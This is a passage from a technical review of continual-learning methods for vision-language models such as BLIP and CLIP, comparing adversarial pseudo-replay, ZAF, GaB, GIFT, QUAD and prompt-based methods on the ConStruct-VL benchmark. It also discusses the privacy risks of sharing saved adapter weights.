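| Altered captions, latest past model | 86.2 (1.4) | 85.9 (1.8) | 86.0 (1.9) |
| Altered captions, all past models | 85.4 (0.75) | 86.9 (1.1) | 87.5 (1.2) |

On the two long streams, altered captions beat every alternative by at least 4.5 points. On the short one, EWC ties with the version that uses only the latest past model. Using all past models always reduces forgetting slightly more, but it gives slightly lower final accuracy on the seven combined tasks.

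When Gao and colleagues later reran the method, it again helped greatly on long streams, but its benefit on the short one was doubtful. With BLIP, adding adversarial pseudo-replay to Layered-LoRA raised final accuracy by 10.6 points on the seven combined tasks and 18.9 on the Visual Genome tasks. On five cleaner tasks, final accuracy barely changed (83.8% without replay, 83.7% with it), although forgetting, measured as the drop from the best earlier score, fell from 9.2 to 6.5 points. Adding the forgotten points back suggests that the model averaged about 91% just after learning each task without replay and 89% with it, and so that replay protected old skills but hindered the learning of new ones. Two other versions of BLIP gained at most 1.4 points on the cleaner tasks. The method was still 4.6, 6.3 and 8.9 points below joint training on the three streams.

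Training with saved copies of earlier models is less sensitive to task order than unprotected training. Smith and colleagues tested all six orders of the colour, material and size tasks. They found an average final accuracy of 89.6% (±0.3 points), five points above sequential fine-tuning and with a much narrower confidence interval. Gao and colleagues measured between 86.0% and 86.6% across three orders of seven tasks.

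### Which part of the method does the work?

Smith and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed or replaced on a sequence of six combined tasks. They left out the large spatial task to save time. All versions used Layered-LoRA.

| Version | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Layered adapters alone | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| With ordinary distillation | 70.8 | 5.7 |
| Captions made more true, all past models | 76.3 | 5.8 |
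| Captions made more true, latest past model | 81.0 | 5.2 |
| Altered images instead of captions | 81.2 | 4.2 |
| Random captions | 82.7 | 2.3 |
| Captions made false, latest past model | 84.7 | 2.3 |
| Captions made false, all past models | 87.1 | 1.6 |

Random captions provide 9 of the 13.4 points that the full method gains over layered adapters alone. A random caption usually mentions different objects, so a model can reject "a red bus in the street" for the dog picture without judging colour or position. Much of the benefit must therefore come from stabilising the model's general response to mismatched captions. The random version differs from ordinary distillation in both its inputs and its loss, and no run changes only one of them, so the table can't show which matters more.

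Captions that target a past model's weaknesses add the remaining 4.4 points. Their advantage over random captions is 6.8 and 9.7 points on the two long streams, but only 2.1 on the four cleaner tasks. This may be because both long streams begin with spatial relations, which random captions rarely test. But the streams also differ in length, order and caption source.

Altering the image worked less well than altering the text. Smith and colleagues attribute this to images being more complex and less structured than text, which makes them harder to change in a useful way.

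### Are false captions easier to generate than true ones?

Earlier pseudo-replay methods for image classifiers tried to recreate examples of what the model had learned. Smith and colleagues argue that with captions, it is easier to create a mismatch than a match. If an image shows a dog, a generator has to identify the dog's actual colour to write a true colour caption, but it can write a false one with almost any other colour.

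They tested this by reversing the gradient steps, so that the altered caption became more probable under the past model. Final accuracy fell from 87.1% to 76.3%. This overstates the difference, because generated true captions worked better with only the latest past model. When both methods used one past model, the gap was 3.7 points (81.0% against 84.7%).

Even this smaller gap may not come from the difficulty of generating true captions, because the experiment started from captions that were already true. A probability of 0.9 can fall by 0.9 but rise by only 0.1, so making a true caption more true leaves almost no change for the current model to match. The reversed version would therefore give a weak training signal even if its captions were perfect. A better test would start from false captions and alter them until the past model gave them a high probability.

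Generated examples of old classes can work well in image classification, where each old class gives the method a target. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2025) stores a prototype for each old class, which is the average of the old model's vectors for that class's images. During later training, it alters new images until the old model's vectors for them are close to the prototype, then trains the new model to match the old model's outputs on the altered images. *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2024) altered images in a similar way to track how the prototypes shift as the model changes.

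Honda divided 100 ImageNet classes into ten tasks. Final accuracy was 60.5% without replay. Replaying the new images nearest to each prototype lowered it to 58.9%, but altering those images before replay raised it to 62.9%. The altered images were visibly noisy, so they did not need to look like the old classes to be useful.

Prototypes, which are averages over old examples, can't provide a comparable target for a caption task. Dogs vary in colour, so an average over old examples can't specify a true colour caption for a new image. Prototypes also come from old data, so they might not count as "data-free" under a strict definition. The evidence therefore supports using false captions when all that remains of an old task is a model for checking whether captions match images, but it doesn't show that generating false examples is better in general.

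### Comparison with stored examples

Smith and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary replay, which stored increasing numbers of real examples from each task. Their method performed about as well as replay with the most stored examples, and better than replay with some of the smaller numbers. This is a strong result for a method that stores no examples, but they measured it by cumulative average, which includes the early stages. On the seven combined tasks, the version that uses all past models has a slightly higher cumulative average than the version that uses only the latest (90.9% against 90.4%), but a lower final accuracy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the final models would be equally good.

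He, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation*, compared final accuracy, though for image classification. They trained CLIP on CIFAR100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, ten classes at a time. For each old class, they selected five new images that already resembled it and altered them to be closer to the class's name and stored prototype. They then trained the current model to match the most recent earlier model's answers on these images.

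Without protection against forgetting, final accuracy was 77.0%. Distillation on randomly chosen new images raised it by 1.5 points, on the selected images without alteration by 3.1, and on the altered images by 5.8. The same number of real old images raised it by 7.0. Altered images therefore gave about four fifths of the benefit of real ones, at least with five images per class. Keeping hundreds of real images might help much more.

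He and colleagues got the best results when they altered images in about ten steps. More steps or larger changes reduced accuracy. They suggest that heavily altered images no longer resemble natural ones, which makes the old model's answers less reliable. Altering a caption too much could cause the same problem for BLIP.

### Training time

Saved models use little memory, but running them takes a lot of time. For every true pair and every past model, the trainer makes ten passes forwards and backwards to alter the caption, plus further passes to compare the two models. Counting the pretrained model, task i has i past models. Over n tasks of equal size, the work of altering captions is therefore proportional to

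$$1+2+\cdots+n=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

This is 28 units for seven tasks and 210 for twenty, and the total nearly quadruples each time the number of tasks doubles. Using only the latest past model takes 7 units for seven tasks and 20 for twenty.

Gao and colleagues ran the full method on seven NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics cards, starting from the version of BLIP with extra NLVR2 training. It took 248 hours on the seven combined tasks, compared with 11 hours for Layered-LoRA alone. It took 103 hours instead of 4 on the Visual Genome tasks, and 73 instead of 6 on the five cleaner tasks. Gao and colleagues' own method, which uses generated examples unrelated to the tasks, took 8 hours on the seven combined tasks and was more accurate.

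Using only the latest past model would avoid most of this overhead. In Smith and colleagues' tests, it gained 0.8 points on the seven combined tasks and lost between 1.0 and 2.4 points on the other sequences. It also needs no separate layers, because the trainer can fold the older adapters into the weights after each task and keep only one active adapter. This version looks like the better choice for most uses, though Gao and colleagues timed only the full version.

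The trainer could also save time by altering each caption only once per task. The past models don't change during training, so the same image and caption should give the same altered text on each of up to twelve passes through the data. Random cropping or other changes to the images between passes would make the match less exact. The method of He and colleagues prepares altered images before each task begins and adds less than 20% to training time. Honda instead regenerates the images throughout training to avoid storing them. This took 31 hours in one test, compared with 3 to 20 hours for three other methods.

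### One probability and a fixed classifier

The replay loss compares one number per caption, the probability of a match. In a multimodal large language model, changing the question may require a different answer rather than a less confident one. The trainer could apply the loss to the probability of the word "yes" in a yes-or-no question. For open answers, the loss would have to compare many probabilities, and the probability of the old answer could fall just because the model now answers in a different format. A method by He and colleagues matches a set of probabilities, one for each old class, but it needs a fixed list of classes.

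The classifier head is another restriction. Smith and colleagues train it on the first task only and then share it among all past and current models, which they acknowledge reduces the model's capacity. If they kept training the shared head, the saved models' outputs would also change, and those models would no longer be reliable teachers.

Saving a separate head for each task would solve that problem and take little storage, since the head holds only about 0.3% of BLIP's weights. But changing the head may itself cause forgetting. Freezing it also improved training that had no protection against forgetting, so freezing it probably helps on ConStruct-VL. It would be more of a problem if later tasks needed kinds of answers that the first task didn't teach.

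### Can saved weights reveal the training data?

Smith and colleagues designed their method for data that is too private to keep. But the method passes on a separate adapter for each private dataset, and a model trained on private data can still contain information about that data.

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered a large share of the training images of some small two-class networks from the weights alone. Their attack uses a theoretical result about where training ends up. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 and φ for the network's output, the direction of the trained weights θ approaches a solution of

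$$\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2 \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; y_i\,\phi(x_i,\theta)\ge 1 \;\text{for all } i,
\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \theta=\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\phi(x_i,\theta),$$

where the λᵢ are non-negative numbers. The second equation expresses the weights as a weighted sum of contributions from individual training examples. An attacker who knows θ can search for images xᵢ and numbers λᵢ that make the two sides equal.

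This attack doesn't transfer directly to BLIP. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) explains that the theory requires a homogeneous network, one whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all its weights are multiplied by c. BLIP's attention and normalisation layers don't meet this requirement, and its training starts from pretrained weights and stops after a few passes. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) lists further limits of the original attack, including the need for very small starting weights and a maximum of 1,000 training examples. It removes some of these limits, extending the attack to more than two classes and, by using weight decay, to ordinary starting weights. Even the smallest ConStruct-VL task in the combined stream has about 5,000 items, which is above the 1,000-example limit.

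*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) describes an attack closer to this setting, which reconstructs training images from vision-language models that write text. The attack gives more weight to the output words that depend most on the image, and it reached 61% accuracy in human evaluation.

Keeping several versions of a model creates an additional risk. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, compared text models before and after an update. They searched for word sequences whose probability had risen most, adding up the rise for each word:

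$$\text{score}(t_1\ldots t_n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[M'(t_k\mid t_{<k})-M(t_k\mid t_{<k})\big].$$

In one test, a model was trained on 20 million word pieces of Reddit comments, then retrained with 940 messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East added. Given the prompt "Turkey", a search that compared the two models ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the updated model did not rank it in the top 10,000.

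Anyone with the Layered-LoRA adapters has this kind of before-and-after pair for every task, since the product AⁱBⁱ is the difference between two consecutive models. Merging the adapters hides the separate steps, but BLIP is public, so anyone with the final weights can still compare them with the original.

Even a small adapter can still leak information about its training data. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could tell if a given text had been part of a language model's LoRA training data. Against Llama-2, the best attacks reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78 on three datasets. AUC here is the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Comparing the adapted model with the public model it started from made the attacks stronger. An institution that receives a ConStruct-VL model for further training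 could make the same comparison.

These attacks show that deleting the photographs and captions doesn't guarantee privacy. They targeted small image classifiers, text models and models that write text, though, so they don't show how much a BLIP adapter reveals about its training data. BLIP's classifier returns only the probability that an image and caption match, which gives an attacker less information than a model that can produce captions would.

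The available protections against leakage partly conflict with the method. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained model, reduced leakage but made the models less useful and required much more computation for training. Restricting users to a limited set of outputs also reduced leakage, without making the models less useful. But adversarial pseudo-replay needs gradients from the past models, so whoever trains the next task must have their weights. The version with random captions needs only the past models' probabilities, so the owner of a private dataset could keep the past model and answer queries about captions, but this version reached 78.6% instead of 85.4% on the seven combined tasks. Ran and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and leaving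 some layers without adapters both reduced the risk while keeping the model useful. Layered-LoRA puts adapters throughout the network, so using the second defence would mean removing some of them.

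## Can unrelated or generated examples replace the old ones?

Adversarial pseudo-replay protects old skills well, but it takes days of computing. It takes less computing to run the old and current models on outside data, which belongs to none of the tasks, and penalise the current model where their answers differ. This is still distillation, but the trainer can choose the data for its variety, and the data has no labels that could conflict with the old model's answers.

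### Distilling on a public image collection

In *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) used outside data to protect CLIP's zero-shot ability, which lets it sort pictures into categories it wasn't trained on. Fine-tuning on a few narrow datasets damages this ability, and replaying CLIP's pretraining data can't restore it because that data is private.

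ZSCL uses 100,000 ImageNet pictures and sentences that don't describe them, taken from Conceptual Captions, a public set of captioned web images. CLIP scores how similar each picture is to each sentence, and a softmax turns each picture's scores into probabilities. During training, ZSCL penalises departures from the original CLIP's probabilities, and does the same for each sentence across a batch of pictures. It also penalises large weight changes and averages weights taken at regular intervals during training.

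Zheng and colleagues trained CLIP on the eleven classification datasets that Peng and colleagues later used. Training without protection lowered average accuracy from 69.4% to 44.6% on datasets the model had not yet learned, while ZSCL kept it at 68.1%. Final accuracy on all eleven datasets was 83.6% with ZSCL and 77.3% without protection.

They also varied the outside data while using only distillation. ImageNet pictures gave a final accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 80.2% for the current task's pictures, 80.8% for pictures of flowers and 80.5% for pictures from a single ImageNet category. Sentences made of random words from CLIP's vocabulary (83.8%) worked slightly better than ImageNet category names (83.0%), so it matters more that the texts are varied than that they make sense.

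The original CLIP was a better teacher than the model from the previous task (83.0% against 80.7%), although it had learned none of the eleven datasets. This success did not carry over to ConStruct-VL. When Gao and colleagues adapted ZSCL to BLIP, final accuracy on the seven combined tasks was 66.9%. That was barely better than full fine-tuning without protection against forgetting, and well below a LoRA adapter that also had no protection. Adding back the accuracy lost to forgetting suggests that BLIP averaged about 83% just after learning each task with ZSCL, and about 91% with unprotected fine-tuning. The original BLIP is mediocre at detecting altered captions, so penalizing the model for departing from its answers probably hinders new learning and does little to preserve what the model has learned since.

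### ZAF: odd captions and an averaged adapter

Gao and colleagues' own method, ZAF (zero-shot antidote to forgetting), uses the model from the end of the previous task as the teacher. Their outside data is 12,358 images and 30,144 short texts. To write the texts, they listed the main objects in the images and asked ChatGPT for words describing shapes, textures, brightness and other properties. They combined objects and properties at random, which produced texts such as "round cat" and "sandy couple". During training, they shuffled the texts so that the texts did not match the images, and nobody labelled any pair as true or false.

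With $P_i$ for the current model's predicted probabilities and $P_{i-1}$ for the teacher's, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \big\lVert P_i(T_{\text{out}},I_{\text{out}})-P_{i-1}(T_{\text{out}},I_{\text{out}})\big\rVert_1 .$$

The second term is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute changes in the predictions. If the teacher gave "sandy couple" a 0.30 probability of matching a street scene, the penalty is the same whether the current model gives it 0.45 or 0.15, because both differ from the teacher's prediction by 0.15. The phrase almost certainly doesn't match the scene, but the loss doesn't use the correct answer.

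The choice of data mattered here too. The penalty worked notably poorly when applied to the current task's data, as with ordinary distillation. Ungrammatical texts also did worse than grammatical ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model learns to reject ungrammatical sentences without using the image, in which case its answers carry little information about visual skills.

ZAF keeps two adapters. The trainer adjusts one of them, AB, by gradient descent, and carries it over from task to task. The other, Ŵ, is a moving average of the first. From the second task on, the trainer updates it at the end of each pass through the data:

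$$\hat W \leftarrow 0.85\,\hat W + 0.15\,AB .$$

The pretrained weights plus Ŵ make up the model that people use, and this model also becomes the teacher for the next task. Training runs for at most twelve passes. Writing out twelve updates gives

$$\hat W_{12} = 0.85^{12}\,\hat W_0 + 0.15\sum_{e=1}^{12}0.85^{\,12-e}A_eB_e, \qquad 0.85^{12}\approx 0.14 .$$

The average from the previous task therefore makes up about 14% of the new average. The other 86% comes from the twelve versions of the trained adapter, including 15% from the last one. After six more tasks of twelve passes each, the average from the first task makes up less than 0.001% of the current average. Averaging alone can't preserve the first skill for that long, so the skill has to survive in the adapter that is still training.

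The results are consistent with this calculation. With averaging but no penalty, BLIP ended at 76.2% on the seven combined tasks, less than a percentage point above a plain LoRA adapter. With any averaging factor from 0.65 to 0.90, ZAF also did better than adversarial pseudo-replay. After twelve updates, the old average keeps only 0.6% of its weight at a factor of 0.65 but 54% at 0.95, where the model learned new tasks poorly.

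### How well ZAF performs

These are the final accuracies for BLIP, in per cent, with forgetting from the best earlier score in brackets:

| Method | Seven combined tasks | Seven Visual Genome tasks | Five cleaner tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, no protection | 75.4 (20.7) | 69.2 (28.2) | 71.5 (22.5) |
| Averaged adapter, no penalty | 76.2 (20.1) | 64.5 (32.6) | 81.9 (12.7) |
| Adversarial pseudo-replay | 87.3 (6.1) | 89.0 (5.8) | 83.7 (6.5) |
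| ZAF | 90.1 (3.3) | 92.5 (2.0) | 89.1 (3.9) |
| Joint training | 91.9 | 95.3 | 92.6 |

ZAF comes within 1.9 to 3.5 points of joint training. Gao and colleagues say the penalty separates remembering from learning, so protecting old skills doesn't slow the learning of new ones. Their figures mostly support this. Adding back the points lost to forgetting gives an average of about 93% just after learning each of the seven combined tasks, with or without the penalty. ZAF's results also varied little across three task orders, ending between 89.7% and 90.7% with the version of BLIP trained on NLVR2.

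On the seven combined tasks, ZAF took 8 hours to train, while the full version of adversarial pseudo-replay took 248. The version that uses only the latest past model would probably take about 70 hours.

### Is outside data better than altered captions?

The penalty can be added to other methods, which Gao and colleagues tried with the NLVR2-trained BLIP. Each table cell shows final accuracy without the penalty, then with it. MoE-Adapters spreads its inputs over several small adapters.

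| Method | Seven combined tasks | Seven Visual Genome tasks | Five cleaner tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single LoRA adapter | 69.6 → 72.5 | 68.7 → 79.1 | 75.6 → 81.6 |
| Layered-LoRA | 80.6 → 83.8 | 73.0 → 84.1 | 83.7 → 86.7 |
| MoE-Adapters | 72.5 → 86.8 | 67.1 → 83.6 | 79.1 → 85.6 |
| Layered-LoRA with adversarial pseudo-replay | 86.0 → 89.6 | 87.0 → 92.1 | 84.4 → 86.9 |
| Averaged adapter (ZAF) | 77.8 → 89.7 | 75.0 → 91.8 | 83.1 → 88.7 |

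The penalty helped in all fifteen comparisons, by 2.6 to 16.8 points. The table also includes Layered-LoRA with each kind of protection, which allows a fairer comparison between outside data and altered captions. Altered captions did better on the two long streams (86.0% and 87.0%, against 83.8% and 84.1%), and outside data did better only on the short one (86.7% against 84.4%). ZAF's lead on long streams therefore depends on combining outside data with the averaged adapter, and doesn't show that outside data is better than altered captions at protecting against forgetting.

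On the seven combined tasks, the penalty alone added 2.9 points to a single adapter, averaging alone added 8.2, and both together added 20.1, more than the sum of the separate gains. One possible reason is that the averaged model is a steadier teacher than the adapter from the end of a task. Averaging may also produce a better final model. Separating these effects would require training with the averaged model only as the teacher, or only as the final model.

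Adding the penalty to adversarial pseudo-replay gave about the same final accuracy as ZAF on the long streams and reduced forgetting further, to 1.3 and 0.9 points. A trainer who can accept the long training time may therefore want to use both.

### How unrelated is the outside data?

Gao and colleagues took their outside images from Visual Genome and Visual Attributes in the Wild, the same collections that supply the tasks' photographs. They describe the outside examples as separate from the tasks, but the images share subjects and style with the old photographs, and the nouns in the texts come from the same images.

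This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for cases where the old data is private. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans could not expect the next institution to have a public collection that resembles them so closely. Gao and colleagues compared different kinds of text, but not images from another source such as ImageNet. ZSCL's success with ImageNet images on quite different datasets is encouraging, but it used a different model and different tasks.

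The texts resemble the old tasks less than the images do. They pair an object with a property and apparently seldom say where one object is relative to another. Yet on the Visual Genome tasks, forgetting averaged only 2.0 points over six old tasks, or 12 points in total, so the spatial relations task can't have lost more than 12 points unless other old tasks improved. Outside data can apparently protect a skill that it doesn't directly test, probably because the same layers compare texts with images in every task.

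### Does the theory explain the result?

Gao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They derive an upper limit on a model's error for a task j after it has learned t tasks, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$E_j \;\le\; \hat E_{1:t} \;+\; \frac{1}{2t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\operatorname{Div}(T_i,T_j)\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(\bar N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\bar N}} .$$

The first term is the average training error on the t tasks so far. The second measures how much task j's data differs from the data of those tasks. The third depends on the model's complexity d (its VC dimension) and the harmonic mean N̄ of the training set sizes. The formula is the same whether j is an old task or a future one, so Gao and colleagues conclude that steady predictions on future tasks are a reliable sign that a model still remembers its old ones.

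The conclusion doesn't follow, because an upper limit only restricts how large an error can get. If both limits are 0.40, the error could be 0.05 on future tasks and 0.35 on old ones. The limits also aren't equal, because the second term depends on the task, and Gao and colleagues expect it to be larger for future tasks.

A deeper problem is that the first term already contains the training error on the old tasks. If BLIP forgets colours, this term rises, and both limits rise with it. For old tasks, the formula roughly implies that test error will be low if training error is still low. But forgetting may have raised the training error, and the trainer can't measure it without the old data. The proposition assumes that each new model's weights stay close to the previous model's, but even a small weight change can raise the error on old tasks.

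The formula probably doesn't apply to BLIP. The adapter has 6.2 million trainable weights, and a neural network's VC dimension, d, is usually at least on the order of its number of weights. The largest ConStruct-VL task has only about 75,000 items. With d so much larger than N̄, the logarithm and the expression under the square root are both negative.

The accuracy heatmaps are better evidence. For each method, Gao and colleagues plotted the full matrix of accuracies, including scores on tasks the model has yet to learn, which researchers usually leave out. Methods with high and steady scores on future tasks also tended to keep high scores on old ones. Adding the penalty to a method improved its scores on both.

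This correlation comes from a visual comparison of a handful of methods. A large change in the shared weights would damage both zero-shot accuracy and accuracy on learned tasks, so one need not cause the other. The link also doesn't always hold for CLIP. When Zheng and colleagues added their weight penalty to distillation, accuracy on datasets not yet learned rose from 58.9% to 67.6%, but final accuracy on all eleven fell from 83.8% to 83.2%. This isn't a clean counterexample, because final accuracy also depends on how well the model learns, but it shows that zero-shot stability can improve a lot without raising final accuracy.

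Even without old data, a trainer can measure how much a model's answers to outside captions change during training. A large change suggests that training may have damaged old skills, but a small one doesn't prove that they are intact.

### Letting the model write its own reminders

A model that can write text can also generate new examples of its old tasks. *One VLM to Keep it Learning* does this with GaB (generation and balancing), a method built on BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model. GaB freezes both and trains only the projection layers between them.

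For each task, GaB trains a second projector alongside the one for answering questions, so that the language model can generate a question and its answer from an image alone. After training on colours, for instance, the model can use this projector to generate "What color is the jacket?" and the answer "orange" from a photograph in a later counting task. GaB freezes and saves one such projector per task. When a new task arrives, the model uses the saved projectors to generate questions and answers like those from earlier tasks about the new images, and the answering projector is trained on these together with the new task's own questions. Inference requires neither the saved projectors nor a task label.

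The generated questions overrepresent the more common phrasings of the real ones. In one task, 55.1% of the real questions began with "what kind" and 44.9% with "what type", but among the generated questions the shares were 90.9% and 9.1%. Training on the generated questions would mostly rehearse the "what kind" form.

GaB therefore records how common each type of question was in the real data. It generates 20,000 examples and selects about 5,000 of them to match those proportions. One version uses the dataset's question-type labels. The other clusters questions by the similarity of their sentence vectors, so it needs no labels.

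The paper tested GaB on ten tasks from VQA v2 and on five from CLOVE, a benchmark with questions about objects, attributes, relations, logic and outside knowledge. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, with forgetting from the best earlier score in brackets:

| Method | VQA v2, ten tasks | CLOVE, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 before training | 40.8 | 24.5 |
| Sequential training | 41.3 (16.0) | 22.7 (22.2) |
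| EWC | 40.6 (9.8) | 23.9 (10.1) |
| GaB, labelled question types | 47.7 (3.6) | 38.3 (2.9) |
| GaB, clusters | 48.4 (1.4) | 36.6 (4.6) |
| Replay of real examples | 46.9 (4.2) | 41.8 (3.1) |
| Joint training | 49.6 | 32.3 |

On VQA v2, GaB matched or beat replay with real examples and came close to joint training. On CLOVE, it scored 3.5 points below replay with real examples but well above joint training. The paper suggests that interference between tasks hurt joint training on CLOVE.

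It's less clear how much balancing contributes. On VQA v2, both balanced versions beat an unbalanced one with 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 generated examples. On CLOVE, clustering raised accuracy from 37.0% to 40.7% in one task order and from 25.5% to 31.6% in another, but lowered it from 29.2% to 26.2% in a third. The first order appears to be the one used in the main results, but there the clustered version scored only 36.6%, which is no better than the 37.0% without clustering. Differences of three or four points on CLOVE may therefore be due to chance or to settings.

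Other ways of generating questions worked less well on VQA v2. Telling the generator which type of question to write gave 44.1%, because it then produced questions that did not suit the picture. Generating only the questions and having the current model answer them gave 45.0%. Generating questions about the old tasks' images gave 38.8%, almost nine points less than using new images. The paper suggests that asking several kinds of question about the same picture helps the model connect its skills. If so, new images would be useful even when the old ones are available.

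The generated answers can be wrong. In one example, the model counted three aeroplanes in a picture of two, and later training would reinforce the error. Generating and balancing also made each pass through the data about 27% slower than ordinary replay, a figure that includes the time to train the extra projector.

GaB also protects privacy less than "data-free" suggests. Each saved projector is trained to generate old questions and answers, so it might reproduce private text word for word. BLIP's caption classifier can't generate text, which makes this leak less likely, but it also means GaB can't run on ConStruct-VL without a different model.

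### Generated images

Zheng and colleagues suggested replacing ZSCL's public images with synthetic ones. *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its method, GIFT, stores the category names from old tasks, adds those from ImageNet and generates a photo of each category it samples. The current CLIP model then learns to match the previous model's similarities between these images and their prompts. Because each image's prompt is known, a second loss can correct the previous model's mistakes. GIFT also uses a version of EWC that recalculates each weight's importance from the generated pairs throughout training, so the importance scores don't become outdated as they do in the original EWC.

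The generator may miss details that distinguish similar categories, such as the tails and engines of two Boeing models, an example from *LoRA-Loop* (Wang, Kim and Betke, 2025). After each task, they therefore train a small adapter for Stable Diffusion on two real pictures per category, and keep only the generated images that CLIP matches best with their prompts. Final accuracy on the eleven datasets was 86.0%, compared with 85.4% for their own run of GIFT and 83.6% for ZSCL. In a second task order, the advantage over GIFT was only 0.3 points. The gain is small given that the generator trains for 100 passes on two old pictures per category and may memorise them.

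Outside or synthetic data isn't essential on this benchmark. *Decomposing and Composing* (2026) uses neither. It combines small parts of a single LoRA adapter and reports a final accuracy 6.0 points above the best earlier method when no task label is available.

Generated images might be harder to use for ConStruct-VL. A category name is enough to request a picture of an aircraft, but rehearsing spatial relations would require pictures that show the correct relation, such as a dog under a couch. If the generator put the dog on top of the couch, the loss that treats the prompts as correct would teach the model to confuse the two relations, which it was meant to prevent.

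### Where does "data-free" end?

The questions-only method from *Ask and Remember* is not quite data-free. *No Images, No Problem* (Marouf, Tartaglione and colleagues, 2025) calls the method QUAD and describes its setting as intermediate. For VQA v2, QUAD keeps 5,000 old questions but no old images or answers. It pairs each question with a new image that shows a suitable object, and the previous model supplies the answer. A second loss keeps the model's attention between words and image regions close to its earlier pattern.

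The old questions stop the model from answering everything in the style of the latest task, such as giving a colour in reply to "how many?". QUAD's final accuracy on VQA v2 was 39.3%, compared with 14.9% for sequential training, 37.5% for the best method that stored complete examples, and 51.6% for joint training. Using the old questions with the previous model's answers alone gave 30.7%, and using the attention loss alone gave 13.3%. On NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos, QUAD beat storing examples by less than a point (31.7% against 30.9%).

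These figures can't be compared directly with GaB's on the same dataset, because QUAD uses an older and weaker model. GaB uses BLIP-2, which scored 40.8% before any training, higher than QUAD's final score. So it remains unclear whether real questions are worth keeping when a model can write its own.

*COMEM* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gains on a stream of ConStruct-VL's concepts. The method builds a graph that links objects, properties and relations from old captions. During later training, it picks connected parts of the graph, such as a brown dog under a couch, and generates matching image features. The current model must respond to these features as the previous model does. This approach suits captions that mix several skills. But the graph also stores a limited number of feature vectors from real images for each concept, so the method isn't entirely free of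 old data.

The methods keep quite different things from old tasks:

| Method | What it keeps from old tasks |
|---|---|
| ZAF | Adapter weights |
| GaB | One question-writing projector per task, and the shares of question types |
| GIFT | The previous model and category names |
| LoRA-Loop | The same, plus an image-generator adapter per task |
| COMEM | The previous model, a concept graph and vectors from real images |
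| QUAD | The previous model and up to 5,000 real questions |

Only QUAD keeps readable parts of old examples. Smith and colleagues excluded REMIND because it stores compressed training data, and COMEM's vectors are closer to that, so COMEM probably fails their definition too. The other four methods meet it, but category names can be sensitive if they are diagnoses, and a generator trained on private pictures may reproduce some of them. ZAF keeps the least and has the strongest results on ConStruct-VL's seven tasks. For a stream of private captions, it is the best-supported of these methods, provided the trainer can find public images similar enough to the old ones.

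## Can a model choose or combine task-specific parts without being told the task?

ZAF trains one adapter on every task, so it has to protect old skills during each new round of training. Another approach gives each task its own part of the model, such as an adapter, and freezes that part when the task ends, so training on spatial relations can't overwrite the colour adapter. With task labels, this prevents forgetting altogether, as the separate adapters in CLiMB did. Without labels, the model has to infer from the input which part to use. If it picks the spatial adapter for a caption with a wrong colour, the result is the same error as if it had forgotten colours.

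### Matching an input to a stored prompt

L2P ("Learning to Prompt") and DualPrompt, two methods from image classification, store what they learn in prompts. A prompt here is a short list of trainable vectors that a frozen model processes alongside the vectors for words or image patches. L2P keeps a pool of prompts and gives each one a key, which is another trainable vector. A frozen encoder turns the input into a query vector q, and the model uses the prompts whose keys k are most similar to it:

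$$\cos(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\|q\|\,\|k\|}.$$

Suppose the query is (0.8, 0.6) and three prompts have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so a model that uses two prompts chooses the first two. Training adjusts the chosen prompts and pulls their keys towards the query, so that the model will choose them again for similar inputs.

For ConStruct-VL, Smith and colleagues gave L2P a pool of 50 prompts of four vectors each, and the model used the five closest. DualPrompt, as used here, combines a six-vector general prompt that all tasks share with a 20-vector expert prompt that it selects by matching. The table shows final accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, average forgetting by the stage-to-stage measure.

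| Method | Seven combined tasks | Seven Visual Genome tasks | Four cleaner tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP before training | 77.8 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 73.9 (6.9) | 78.0 (6.9) | 80.2 (7.4) |
| L2P | 67.0 (6.7) | 60.9 (17.1) | 62.3 (16.0) |
| DualPrompt | 58.6 (9.5) | 65.6 (7.1) | 60.1 (8.1) |

Both methods ended well below untrained BLIP on every stream, and below fine-tuning with no protection. Poor tuning is probably not the reason, because Smith and colleagues searched over prompt lengths and positions, found that inserting prompts throughout the model worked best, and checked that their versions reproduced the published results on images.

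The researchers suspect that prompts work when the frozen encoder already has most of the knowledge the tasks require, as in image classification, and that judging altered captions requires larger changes inside the encoders. Consistent with this, BLIP with frozen encoders and a trainable classifier head reached 64.9% on the seven combined tasks, close to L2P's score.

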